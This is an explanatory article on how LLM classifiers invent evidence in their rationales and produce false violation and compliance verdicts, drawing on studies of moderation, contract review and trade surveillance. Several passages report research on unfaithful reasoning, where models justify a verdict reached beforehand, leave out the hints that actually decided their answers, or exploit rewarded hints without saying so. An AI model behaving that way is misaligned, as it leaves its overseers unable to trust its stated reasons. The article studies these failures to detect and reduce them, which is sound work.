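# Invented evidence in LLM classifiers: how it produces false violation and false compliance verdicts, and how to reduce it

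## What an LLM classifier does and what counts as invented evidence

An LLM classifier is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives) that is given a text and one or more rules and answers whether the text complies. Platforms use such classifiers to check users' posts, companies use them on contracts and other regulated documents, and AI developers use them on the output of their own models. The classifier usually explains its answer. Sometimes the explanation relies on something that is not in the text, or on a rule that nobody wrote, and the answer is wrong as a result.

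### From text and rule to verdict

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as Meta runs it. The prompt combines a task instruction, the policy, and the content to judge. The model produces a chain of reasoning, a label (violation or non-violation), and a probability for that label. The operator picks a threshold τ, and a text counts as a violation when P(violation | q) ≥ τ, where q is the whole prompt. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more texts that comply with the policy.

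An LLM classifier judges one text against one rule. Its verdict is either violation or compliance, and its rationale is the explanation it gives for that verdict. A typical output in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contains a violation flag, the identifiers of the rules that apply, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale. Many systems make the rationale optional. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes an Nvidia guard model with a fast mode for front-line filtering and a reasoning mode for audits. A model that returns only a verdict can still misread the text, but it gives no rationale that anyone could check.

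In a made-up example, an advertisement reads, "Our savings bond has paid 5% a year since 2019. Talk to an adviser before you invest." Rule A forbids promising future returns, and Rule B requires a warning that capital is at risk. A classifier should find that the advertisement complies with Rule A, because it reports past payments without promising future returns, and violates Rule B, because advice to see an adviser does not warn that capital is at risk.

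### Kinds of classifier and where they work

The simplest LLM classifier is a general-purpose model with the policy pasted into its prompt. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several such models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, using a policy of 177 rules and about 3,000 words.

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are trained on particular harm categories, and they may keep using those categories even when the prompt contains a different policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that one such model, Qwen3Guard, accepts a policy as context but still uses its own categories.

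Policy-reading guard models are meant to solve this. Their developers train them to apply whatever rules the prompt supplies, and the task definition in *SingGuard* (2026) requires the decision to rest on that policy. The best-known is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with traditional moderation classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples and are never given the policy.

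Models specialised for safety classification have not reliably done better than general-purpose ones. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 11.5% under its own categories and 7.5% under Bluesky's policy. The general model from which Meta built it flagged 6.7%. Shieldstral, a guard model that takes a policy as input, flagged 34%, compared with 9.7% for its general-purpose counterpart. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports better results for its own specialised model. On test items that each carried several policies, the larger version got every label right 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the untuned model. This measure is demanding, since one wrong label fails the whole item, but the larger version still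 gave at least one wrong verdict on more than half the items.

Content moderation is the largest use. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning of this kind has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. In regulatory and legal work, the text is a contract, a filing or an advertisement, and the rule comes from a statute or a company's compliance manual.

A third use is grading AI models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and a classifier can compare a model's answers with such a document just as it compares a post with a platform policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied a similar use, in which classifiers read the record of an AI agent's actions together with a written safety policy and return "safe" or "unsafe". Benchmarks then use those verdicts as ground truth,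 so a classifier's error becomes an error in the agent's published safety score.

### Which kind of hallucination matters

Researchers call it hallucination when a language model produces plausible content that is false or unsupported. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes content that conflicts with real-world knowledge (a failure of factuality) from content that conflicts with the material in the prompt (a failure of faithfulness). In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes has no address because he is fictional. That answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which source has authority. The paper's definition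 requires an evaluator to declare that source in advance.

A classifier's statements should be judged against the text and rule it was given. If the advertisement claims that the savings bond pays 5%, a model that reports this claim has read it correctly, even if the bond really paid 3%. Invented evidence is a statement in the rationale about the text or the rule that its source does not support. Liu and colleagues would count only false claims as hallucinations and set aside those whose truth nobody can determine. That makes little difference here, because we can check whether a phrase occurs in an advertisement.

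The best current models rarely misreport information they observe directly. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial environments with fully known facts, found this problem "near-solved" for frontier models, though memory errors persisted. But a two-sentence advertisement is an easy case. Contracts run to many pages, and operators who need thousands of verdicts an hour often choose small, cheap models.

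### Five forms of invented evidence

The simplest form of invented evidence is a quotation that does not appear in the source. For example, a model puts "guaranteed 5%" in quotation marks and attributes it to an advertisement that does not contain those words. *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT had to extract principles of law from court judgments. For one judgment it returned three principles, the median number for earlier cases, and the output looked normal, but all three were fabricated and on topics unrelated to the source. For another it mixed genuine and fabricated extracts, so a reviewer who confirms one quotation learns little about whether the next is real.

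A distorted paraphrase starts from real words but changes what they commit the writer to. "Has paid 5%" becomes "promises 5%", or "talk to an adviser" becomes "warns of the risk". Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, measured this kind of drift in 510 commercial contracts. Four models searched for clauses of 41 types, and a fifth compared what they extracted with expert annotations. Even when a model correctly detected a clause, the content it extracted conflicted with the annotation 51% to 57% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same overall rate, about 52%, but GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that weren't in the contract, while Qwen3-32B tended to drop conditions that were. This difference in direction is more trustworthy than the 52% figure, which comes from a single model applying a strict rubric, and nobody checked its labels against human ones.

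A model can also quote real text but attribute it to the wrong source, because a classifier's prompt contains more than the text being judged. OpenAI's policy template asks for four to six short examples near the boundary of the rule, and Meta's sample prompt includes the account's biography and recent posts. Suppose Rule A includes the example "Guaranteed 5% every year!" and the model attributes those words to the advertisement. Searching the whole prompt will find the phrase and seem to confirm the quotation, so only a search limited to the advertisement exposes the error. ChatGPT made a related mistake in the court study, sometimes citing an earlier file as the source of an extract instead of the judgment it was analysing.

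A model can invent parts of the rule as well as parts of the text. It may state that Rule A bans any mention of past returns, or that Rule B exempts advertisements that send readers to an adviser, when neither provision exists. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given, but does not say how often this happens. *LPG* (2026), which presents another guard model, describes free-form reasoning that reads the policy superficially and relies instead on notions of safety learned in training. A reviewer who checks only the quotations from the advertisement will miss invented provisions, because those quotations may all be accurate.

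The last kind of invented evidence is a claim that something is missing when it is present. If the advertisement had ended with "Your capital is at risk" and the model reported no risk warning, the report would be as much an invention as a fake quotation. *ContractEval* (2025) counted how often models from that year answered "no related clause" when the contract did contain one. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and more than 30% for a compressed 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched off. Size alone does not explain the spread, because Gemma 3 4B, with about half as many parameters as that Qwen3 model, never made the mistake. To check a claimed absence, a reviewer has to read the whole text, because there is no quoted passage to look up.

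### Correct reading, poor judgment

A classifier can describe the text and the rule accurately and still reach a bad verdict. Suppose the model reports that the bond "has paid 5% a year since 2019", adds that many readers will take this record as a promise, and finds a violation of Rule A. The verdict is wrong, or at least open to dispute, but the model has invented nothing. A clearer rule might help, but checking the quotation against the advertisement will not.

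Majumdar and colleagues found many disagreements of this sort. Gemma 4 labelled a post with a crude insult to Christ as intolerance, citing the religious target, while Qwen3.5 labelled it as rude, citing the language. Both descriptions fit the post. When two of the researchers judged which decision was better in such cases, their own agreement was only fair (Cohen's κ of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Verdicts can also change with the policy's wording. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, had three annotators confirm that its meaning was unchanged, and saw up to 9.1% of verdicts flip beyond the variation between identical runs. Such flips show that the verdicts are unstable, but not that the model invented evidence.

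Paraphrases are the hardest statements to sort into reports of the text and judgments about it. "The advertisement implies a guarantee" could be a distorted report of the words or an opinion about their effect. A workable test is whether two careful readers with no stake in the verdict could settle whether the statement is true by looking at the text. OpenAI's sample rationale contains both kinds of statement: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." Readers can check the text for the comparison, but whether it dehumanises is a judgment.

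### Which way the error runs

A text breaks a prohibition, such as Rule A, by containing something, and breaks a requirement, such as Rule B, by lacking something. The same invented evidence therefore has opposite effects under the two kinds of rule.

| | Model reports something the text lacks | Model denies something the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition** | False violation | False compliance |
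| **Requirement** | False compliance | False violation |

A false violation is a violation verdict on a text that complies, and a false compliance is a compliance verdict on a text that breaks the rule. A model that wrongly reports a "guaranteed 5%" in the savings advertisement produces a false violation of Rule A. A model that wrongly reports a risk warning there produces a false compliance with Rule B. The table does not cover inventions about the rule itself. Whatever the type of rule, an invented ban makes a violation verdict more likely, and an invented exception makes a compliance verdict more likely.

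So whether a model's errors make it strict or lenient depends on whether the rule requires or forbids the content. In the contract study by Yadav and Gurugubelli, Gemini 3 Flash reported 19.1% of absent clauses as present and missed only 4.5% of those that were there, while Llama 3.3 70B reported 7.7% of absent clauses as present and missed 18.0% of those that were there. If the clause were mandatory, Gemini would tend to pass defective contracts and Llama to reject sound ones. If it were forbidden, the reverse would be true. Requirements may be harder than prohibitions for current models to check. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about legal sources and found them better at spotting an explicit contradiction than at noticing that support was missing, which is the skill needed to catch a missing risk warning.

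Precision is the share of a classifier's violation verdicts that are correct, so false violation verdicts lower it. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches, and it falls with each false compliance verdict. The base rate is the share of all texts that break the rule.

On the random Bluesky posts, where 2.7% were violations, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. At those rates, in 1,000 posts with 27 violations, the model would catch about 18 violations, miss 9 and wrongly flag about 15 compliant posts. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where 83.7% were violations, the same model with the same policy had a precision of 0.88. When violations are rare, a classifier has many more compliant posts to get wrong. If it invented a violation in just 1% of the 973 compliant posts, it would add about ten false violations to its 18 correct ones.

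## Why a model invents evidence for its verdict

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything already in the prompt and the output. A statement about the advertisement therefore doesn't have to be based on the advertisement. It can also come from a verdict the model is already likely to give, a similar rule in its training data, or the wording of the question.

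Training that rewards only the final label is the best-supported cause of invented evidence, because Meta's researchers observed its effects in moderation classifiers. Experiments on classifiers are also relevant to two other causes, learned norms and leading questions, but they mostly counted wrong verdicts rather than invented evidence. Support for three more possible causes, early verdicts, forced choices and overloaded prompts, comes mainly from research on other tasks or from theory.

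### Verdicts that come before the evidence

A model may reach a verdict while reading the text and then write a rationale to support it, so the rationale may not describe how the model reached the verdict. The text usually contains real support for a correct verdict, but to support a wrong one, the model must either misstate the facts or draw a conclusion that does not follow from them.

Suppose a model leans towards finding a violation of Rule A as soon as it reads "5% a year", because many advertisements with such figures in its training data were scams. The advertisement says "has paid 5%" and promises nothing. The model can misreport this as "promises 5%" to support its verdict, or it can report the words correctly and find a violation anyway.

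In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues looked for this pattern by altering the reasoning that Claude models wrote before answering (the chain of thought). They cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning, and on others hardly at all.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of two-answer question and recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) just before it began to reason. They subtracted the average activations before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, which gave a direction. To predict each answer to new questions, they scored how closely the activations pointed along that direction. They evaluated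 these scores by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the question was whether some social behaviour is acceptable, the task closest to content moderation, the AUC was at least 0.993 for every model. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped accuracy most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

The researchers then added this direction to the activations while the model wrote, pushing it towards the wrong answer. The answer often flipped, and in some cases the reasoning changed to match. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi now wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the opposite answer. In other cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) similarly describes a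 model that notes that skills come from experience and height from genetics, which both support option B, but then answers D.

A fixed wrong answer can lead a model to invent premises, but the experiment does not show how often this happens without interference. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. The push also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so part of its effect may have bypassed the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on a reasoning model (one trained to deliberate in writing before it answers), they had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it.

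Tests of larger reasoning models usually plant a hint in the question, such as a user's opinion, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend on the scoring method, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

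Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This matters for classifiers because the rationale that an operator stores is often part of the final answer. A rationale that omits the real cause of a verdict does not necessarily invent evidence, and it may still describe the text accurately. But *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, connects omission with invention, reporting that models given an answer as a hint often invent a derivation that leads to it.

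Other researchers are more optimistic about written explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations are faithful in the sense that they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. An explanation can do this and still contain invented evidence. Suppose a model always treats past returns as promises, and says that an advertisement reporting a 5% past return "promises 5%". This explanation helps an observer predict the model's next verdict, but it misreports the advertisement.

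A rationale written after the verdict can still be true. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain denials already issued by rule-based programs, such as eligibility checks for US public housing. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations named a reason that caused the denial. These figures don't measure whether the explanations also contained false statements, but they suggest that models can usually find real support for a correct verdict.

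### Asking for the rationale before the verdict

If the output format puts the verdict first, the model writes the rationale too late for it to influence the verdict, so the rationale can only justify it. Putting the rationale first gives the model a chance to quote the advertisement, take "has paid" into account and reach a different verdict. It does not guarantee this, since the models that Cox and colleagues tested were often committed to an answer before they wrote any reasoning.

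Experiments on the order have produced mixed results:

- *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested ChatGPT-era methods on film reviews. Accuracy in judging sentiment was 85% with the explanation first, 88% with the prediction first and 92% with no explanation. The explanations were importance scores for individual words, which may be a poor way to reason about sentiment.
- *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that explaining first did not make explanations more faithful, perhaps because the tasks did not require reasoning in advance.
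- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that LLM judges wrote before their verdicts. Results generally got worse on easier items. On harder ones, weaker judges often got worse while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

In content moderation, Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested two models with deliberation on and off and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. When the models had to name every category of violation in a post, deliberation lowered the F1 averaged over categories from 0.57 to 0.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.58 to 0.52 for GLM-4.5. When they had to apply rules that changed with the context, deliberation raised DeepSeek's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowered GLM's from 0.57 to 0.55. None of these experiments counted invented statements about the text, so they do not show whether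 deliberation makes such statements more or less common.

Writing the rationale first also affects how confident the model appears. Liu and colleagues express the probability of a verdict *y* for a prompt *q* as an average over the rationales *r* that the model might write:

P(y | q) = Σᵣ P(y | r, q) · P(r | q)

A classifier that writes a single rationale reports only its confidence given that rationale, P(y | r, q). Suppose the model invents a promise of future returns in 3 of 10 runs, and in those runs gives a violation of Rule A a probability of 0.98. In the other 7 runs it reads the advertisement correctly and gives 0.02. The average, about 0.31, reflects the model's uncertainty, but any single run looks almost certain, so high confidence is weak evidence that the rationale is accurate.

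At Meta, averaging over several sampled rationales raised recall by 0.03 to 0.05 on one task at 90% precision. On another task, a prompt that asked for a first decision, then answers to specific questions about the content, then a final decision raised recall from 0.05 to 0.59 at the same precision. These gains show that the scores separated violations from compliant content better, but they don't show that the rationales contained fewer inventions.

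### Only two permitted answers

Sometimes the material does not settle the question. Suppose the classifier receives only the first page of the savings advertisement, and the risk warning that Rule B requires might be on a second page. The correct answer is that the first page is not enough to decide. If the prompt accepts only "violation" or "compliance" and also demands a reason, the model may write, without evidence, "the advertisement contains no risk warning anywhere" or "the terms overleaf include the warning".

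*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why models might guess in such cases. It argues that some errors originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model will make errors wherever its training data give it no way to tell the two apart. The paper also argues that later training and the benchmarks developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a poor guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance, which earns zero.

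*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the average score for answering becomes p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure.

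A two-answer prompt removes "I don't know" altogether, which makes it stricter than the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A model that cannot tell must then guess the verdict, but it could still write that the page does not settle the matter. It is pushed to invent evidence when the prompt also asks for a reason that supports the chosen answer and training has rewarded confident answers. This explanation is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and from the scoring of general benchmarks, not from an experiment that compared classifiers with two and three permitted answers.

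Telling the model what to do when in doubt can make the forced choice less arbitrary. In their prompt for changing rules, Dong and colleagues let the model answer only true or false to whether a post is safe, but tell it that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. This works for prohibitions such as Rule A, but for a requirement such as Rule B it would pass advertisements in which nobody has found a risk warning. Letting the model return "cannot decide" avoids the problem, but someone then has to handle the undecided cases.

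### Familiar rules that replace the supplied one

A classifier's training data includes many rules that resemble the one in its prompt. Financial regulators, for example, commonly require advertisements that quote past returns to warn that past performance is no guarantee of future results. A model that has learned this norm may report that the savings advertisement "violates Rule A by quoting past returns without a disclaimer". Rule A forbids only promises of future returns, so the model has invented part of the rule and produced a false violation. If the supplied rule were stricter than the usual norm, relying on the norm would produce false compliance.

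*LPG* described guard models that fall back on notions of safety from training. Dong and colleagues tested this in moderation by asking more than 20 models to judge 2,000 posts under four rule sets. Each rule set lists what is forbidden and permits everything else. The shopping review rules forbid all insults, while the esports chat rules forbid insults about gender but allow most others. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that offensive words triggered the models' safety training even where the rules permitted them.

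The drop in precision is weaker evidence than it looks. Forbidden behaviour is more than twice as common under the shopping rules, according to the benchmark's label counts, and that alone would raise precision there. Dong and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that models apply rules poorly when the rules change with the context. A committee of three LLMs supplied most of the labels, and humans decided only when all three disagreed, so learned norms may have influenced the labels too.

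In one published rationale, GPT-4o mini flagged a post because its language could count as an insult, "which is not permitted under the ruleset", although the rules did not forbid insults. It described the post fairly but invented the ban. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly stated that insults were permitted when they judged the same post. In a more extreme case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused the task, giving no usable answer for more than 90% of posts under three of the four rule sets, and Dong and colleagues excluded it from the main comparison.

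Research in cryptography provides stronger evidence that prior knowledge can override a supplied specification. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a published standard for digital signatures that probably appears often in training data. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, altered a formal description of the standard in 1,500 ways. For each version, they asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write a program that produces data in the altered format, and told it not to correct the description. In 17 cases (1.1%), the program followed the real standard and did not implement the alteration at all.

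The model ignored changes more often when the altered version looked more familiar. In 99 versions, only a constraint had changed, such as the minimum length of a field, and the data layout was intact. The model ignored 8.1% of these changes. Kozyreva and Hoque suggest that it recognised the format and substituted what it knew for the changed detail. Their overall hallucination rate of 82.5% also includes miscalculated lengths, contradictory specifications and other errors, so it does not measure this effect alone.

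This result comes from one model writing code, and 8.1% of 99 is only eight programs. If classifiers behave the same way, the rules most at risk are those that differ from a well-known rule in a single condition. For example, a company might allow advertisements to show past returns only if the returns cover at least ten years, when the familiar minimum is five. A model that applies the five-year minimum without stating it would give a plausible rationale, and a reviewer who knows the usual rule might not notice the error.

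### Questions that presuppose a violation

The question "Which rule does this advertisement break?" presupposes that the advertisement breaks one. Suppose the savings advertisement also included the sentence "Your capital is at risk", so that it complied with both rules. A model that accepts the premise still has to name a rule and cite evidence for its choice, and "5% a year" is the phrase that looks most like a promise. A question can also presuppose compliance. When asked "How does this advertisement warn readers about risk?", a model may present "Talk to an adviser" as the warning, even for the original version, which contains no warning.

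*FramingQA* (2026) tested questions with such assumptions built in, covering law, medicine, finance and robotics. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question changed. The paper attributes this to reasoning from a false premise rather than to social pressure. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) treats framing as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Its test asks for a verdict with two possible answers, adds a sentence saying the user is certain one of them is right, and then reverses that sentence. Removing the operator's opinions from a prompt addresses sycophancy, but a question with a false premise needs rewriting.

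There are figures for classifiers that look for security flaws in computer code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) gave models the same code with neutral, positive and negative framings of the task, each in two variants. The results for code in C and C++ show how far the framing moved their verdicts:

| Model and framing | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, neutral | 52% | 49% |
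| Llama 3.3, positive (variant 1) | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3, positive (variant 2) | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 4, neutral | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 4, positive (variant 1) | 54% | 57% |
| Llama 4, negative (variant 2) | 97% | 99% |

These models could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code, and the framing changed how much they flagged without making them better at telling the two apart. Framing should have less effect when the text makes the answer clear, so the figures probably overstate the effect on easy cases such as the savings advertisement. They also cover only verdicts, not the rationales given for them. *Beyond True or False* (2026) classifies the reasoning errors in LLM reports on code vulnerabilities. Its categories include invented facts, such as variables that do not exist in the code, but it does not link them to the framing of the question.

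A leading phrase does not always make a model report false violations. One prompt in the GMP benchmark tells the model to determine which of 12 policies "the text violates", but also states that a text may violate none of them. Most models correctly found no violation in compliant posts, often more than 93% of the time. The explicit "none" option may offset much of the phrase's suggestion, although the benchmark did not test the prompt without it.

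### More material to confuse

Operators often add background to a prompt to improve the model's verdicts. But the added text also contains names, numbers and phrases that the model could attribute to the wrong source. For instance, a model checking an advertisement might mistake an example in the policy for part of the advertisement.

The clearest measurement comes from *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), in which LLMs wrote rules for software that detects network intrusions rather than classifying texts. Every prompt described a network and its known vulnerabilities, and some also included code for exploiting them. The researchers counted rules that contained IP addresses missing from the network description or referred to unrelated vulnerabilities. Adding the exploit code raised their share from 2.81% to 12.91%.

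Di Filippo and colleagues suggest three reasons. The models had more information to keep apart, they may have copied example addresses from the exploit code, and the code may have encouraged them to write more specific rules than they could support. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the exploit code both added distracting details and lengthened the average input from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000. Most of the invented details were IP addresses, and the researchers suspect that some came from rules the models had memorised in training, which would be a case of prior knowledge intruding.

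The extra material also helped by raising the share of rules with valid syntax from 67% to 75%, mainly because larger models could handle the long prompts. An operator who adds background to a classifier's prompt may face a similar trade-off, with better verdicts on some texts and more misattributed details on others, but the size of the effect in this study does not apply to classification.

### Training that rewards only the final label

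Developers often improve classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs for each prompt and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In the method that Liu and colleagues used at Meta, the training signal for output *i* is its advantage over the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the output's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid division by zero.

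Suppose two outputs correctly label the savings advertisement as compliant with Rule A. One is based on the fact that the advertisement reports only past payments, while the other quotes a sentence, "Returns are not guaranteed", that is not in the advertisement. If the reward checks only the label, both outputs get the same reward and the same advantage, so training favours the invented evidence as much as the accurate reading. Accuracy figures will not reveal the difference because they also check only the label.

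Liu and colleagues found that such rewards shortened moderation models' reasoning during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, often leaving little more than a label. The models also increasingly wrote rationales to fit the label instead of working from the content. Measured factual errors appeared to fall, but Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the shorter outputs, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong. An operator who counts errors per rationale could mistake this drop for better grounding.

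The type of error also depended on where training started. When reinforcement learning began from a base model, the outputs became disorganised and often ignored or misread instructions. A model that first learned from worked examples kept its reasoning well organised but made more factual errors, writing plausible rationales that the policy in the prompt did not support. Well-organised reasoning was therefore not a sign of accuracy. LLM-based tools scored these errors, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the results are still the most direct evidence that a training method can cause classifiers to invent evidence.

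Research on general reasoning models supports this. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning rewarded models for outcomes. The models learned to exploit hints that earned the reward, but mentioned the hints in less than 2% of their written reasoning.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added three rewards to the one for a correct label and weighted all four equally. The added rewards were for following the required format, keeping the reasoning within a target length, and meeting a rubric for the reasoning. The rubric covers whether the reasoning follows the instructions, agrees with the policy and applies the right criteria, and the score comes from either an LLM judge or human annotations.

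On one task, adding a length reward and a rubric to the label and format rewards raised the F1 of Qwen3 8B from 0.49 to 0.61. The length reward alone made no difference to that model, so the gain came with the rubric. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 with both. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (for Qwen3 8B, 0.41 to 0.58 before and 0.51 to 0.71 after). F1 also measures only verdicts. The rubric rewards accurate rationales, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many unsupported statements remained after training with it. An LLM judge that misreads the policy could also reward invented evidence.

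## Recognising false violations and false compliance

A reviewer can compare a model's rationale with the text and the rule, but cannot see what caused the verdict. Certain mistakes recur, and most are recognisable. False violations often arise when a model counts nearby material, quoted words or an intention nobody expressed against a text. False compliance often arises when a model accepts loosely related wording as meeting a requirement, applies an exception that the rule does not contain, or relies on a clause that the document lacks. Many studies publish verdicts without rationales, so they can show that a model was wrong but not that it invented evidence.

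### Suspicion from nearby material

When a prompt includes earlier posts in a thread or neighbouring entries in a log, the model may treat something suspicious there as evidence against a harmless text. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give examples from financial surveillance in *ReguSim*. They generated 225 artificial trading scenarios and marked 900 trades in them, half of which belonged to one of five patterns of market manipulation. One pattern, churning, is heavy buying and selling that leaves the trader's holding almost unchanged. For each marked trade, a model saw up to four trades before it and four after it, with neutral codes in place of traders' names. The prompt told the model to classify only the marked trade.

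In one scenario, trader A repeatedly bought and sold 300 shares at a time. The marked trade was a purchase of 29 shares by a different trader, B, who then sold 39. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable correctly found no manipulation in B's purchase. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash classified it as wash trading, in which one trader buys and sells similar quantities within a short time. A's activity may have made B's purchase look suspicious, but B's own trades also loosely fit the description of wash trading. The verdicts that Luo and colleagues print for this case do not show which explanation is right.

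An earlier round of the study, with GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, offers better support. After examining cases from a set of 90 marked trades, Luo and colleagues concluded that the models were using suspicious neighbouring trades as evidence about the marked trade. In three published cases, two of churning and one of pump-and-dump (buying to push up a price, then selling), all three models flagged a harmless trade that a simple rule-based detector passed. The detector applies fixed thresholds to facts such as order size, cancellations and turnover. In another churning case, it made the same mistake as the models. These cases are illustrations and don't show how common the error is.

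In the main test of 900 trades, the rule-based detector had higher precision than any of the LLMs:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Rule-based detector | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

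These are averages over 45 combinations of pattern, difficulty and market, so an F1 can be lower than both the precision and the recall beside it. The rule-based detector did better than the LLMs only on precision, since Claude Fable and Kimi K3 matched its F1. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did much better than everything else. But Luo and colleagues had trained it on 900 labelled trades, while the LLMs received no examples. Some labels also depended on facts outside the displayed trades, such as where a trading period ended, so missing information may explain some of the errors.

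The models' F1 was also 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the original names, which hinted at each trader's role. Those hints were accurate, but a real account name that only sounds suspicious could mislead a model.

A rationale that describes a pattern without tying it to the item under review is a sign of a false verdict. "Repeated 300-share purchases and sales suggest manipulation" would fairly describe the scenario above, but A made those trades, not the person under review. A reviewer can strike out every statement about other people's trades or posts and see whether the rest still supports the verdict. Some context has to stay. For example, the same trader's other trades are relevant under a rule against churning.

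### Quoted words treated as the writer's own

Suppose a consumer group writes, "Avoid any bond that promises a guaranteed 5% a year." A classifier that flags this warning under Rule A has treated the mention of a promise as a promise. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured this error on counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful or false statements) in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. One reply in their data rejects the charge that Jews are greedy by tracing it to medieval stereotypes, and has to repeat the charge to do so.

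The tests covered GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. When asked whether a reply used or mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of replies to hate speech and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. When asked whether the reply was itself hateful or misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% and 10.2%, respectively.

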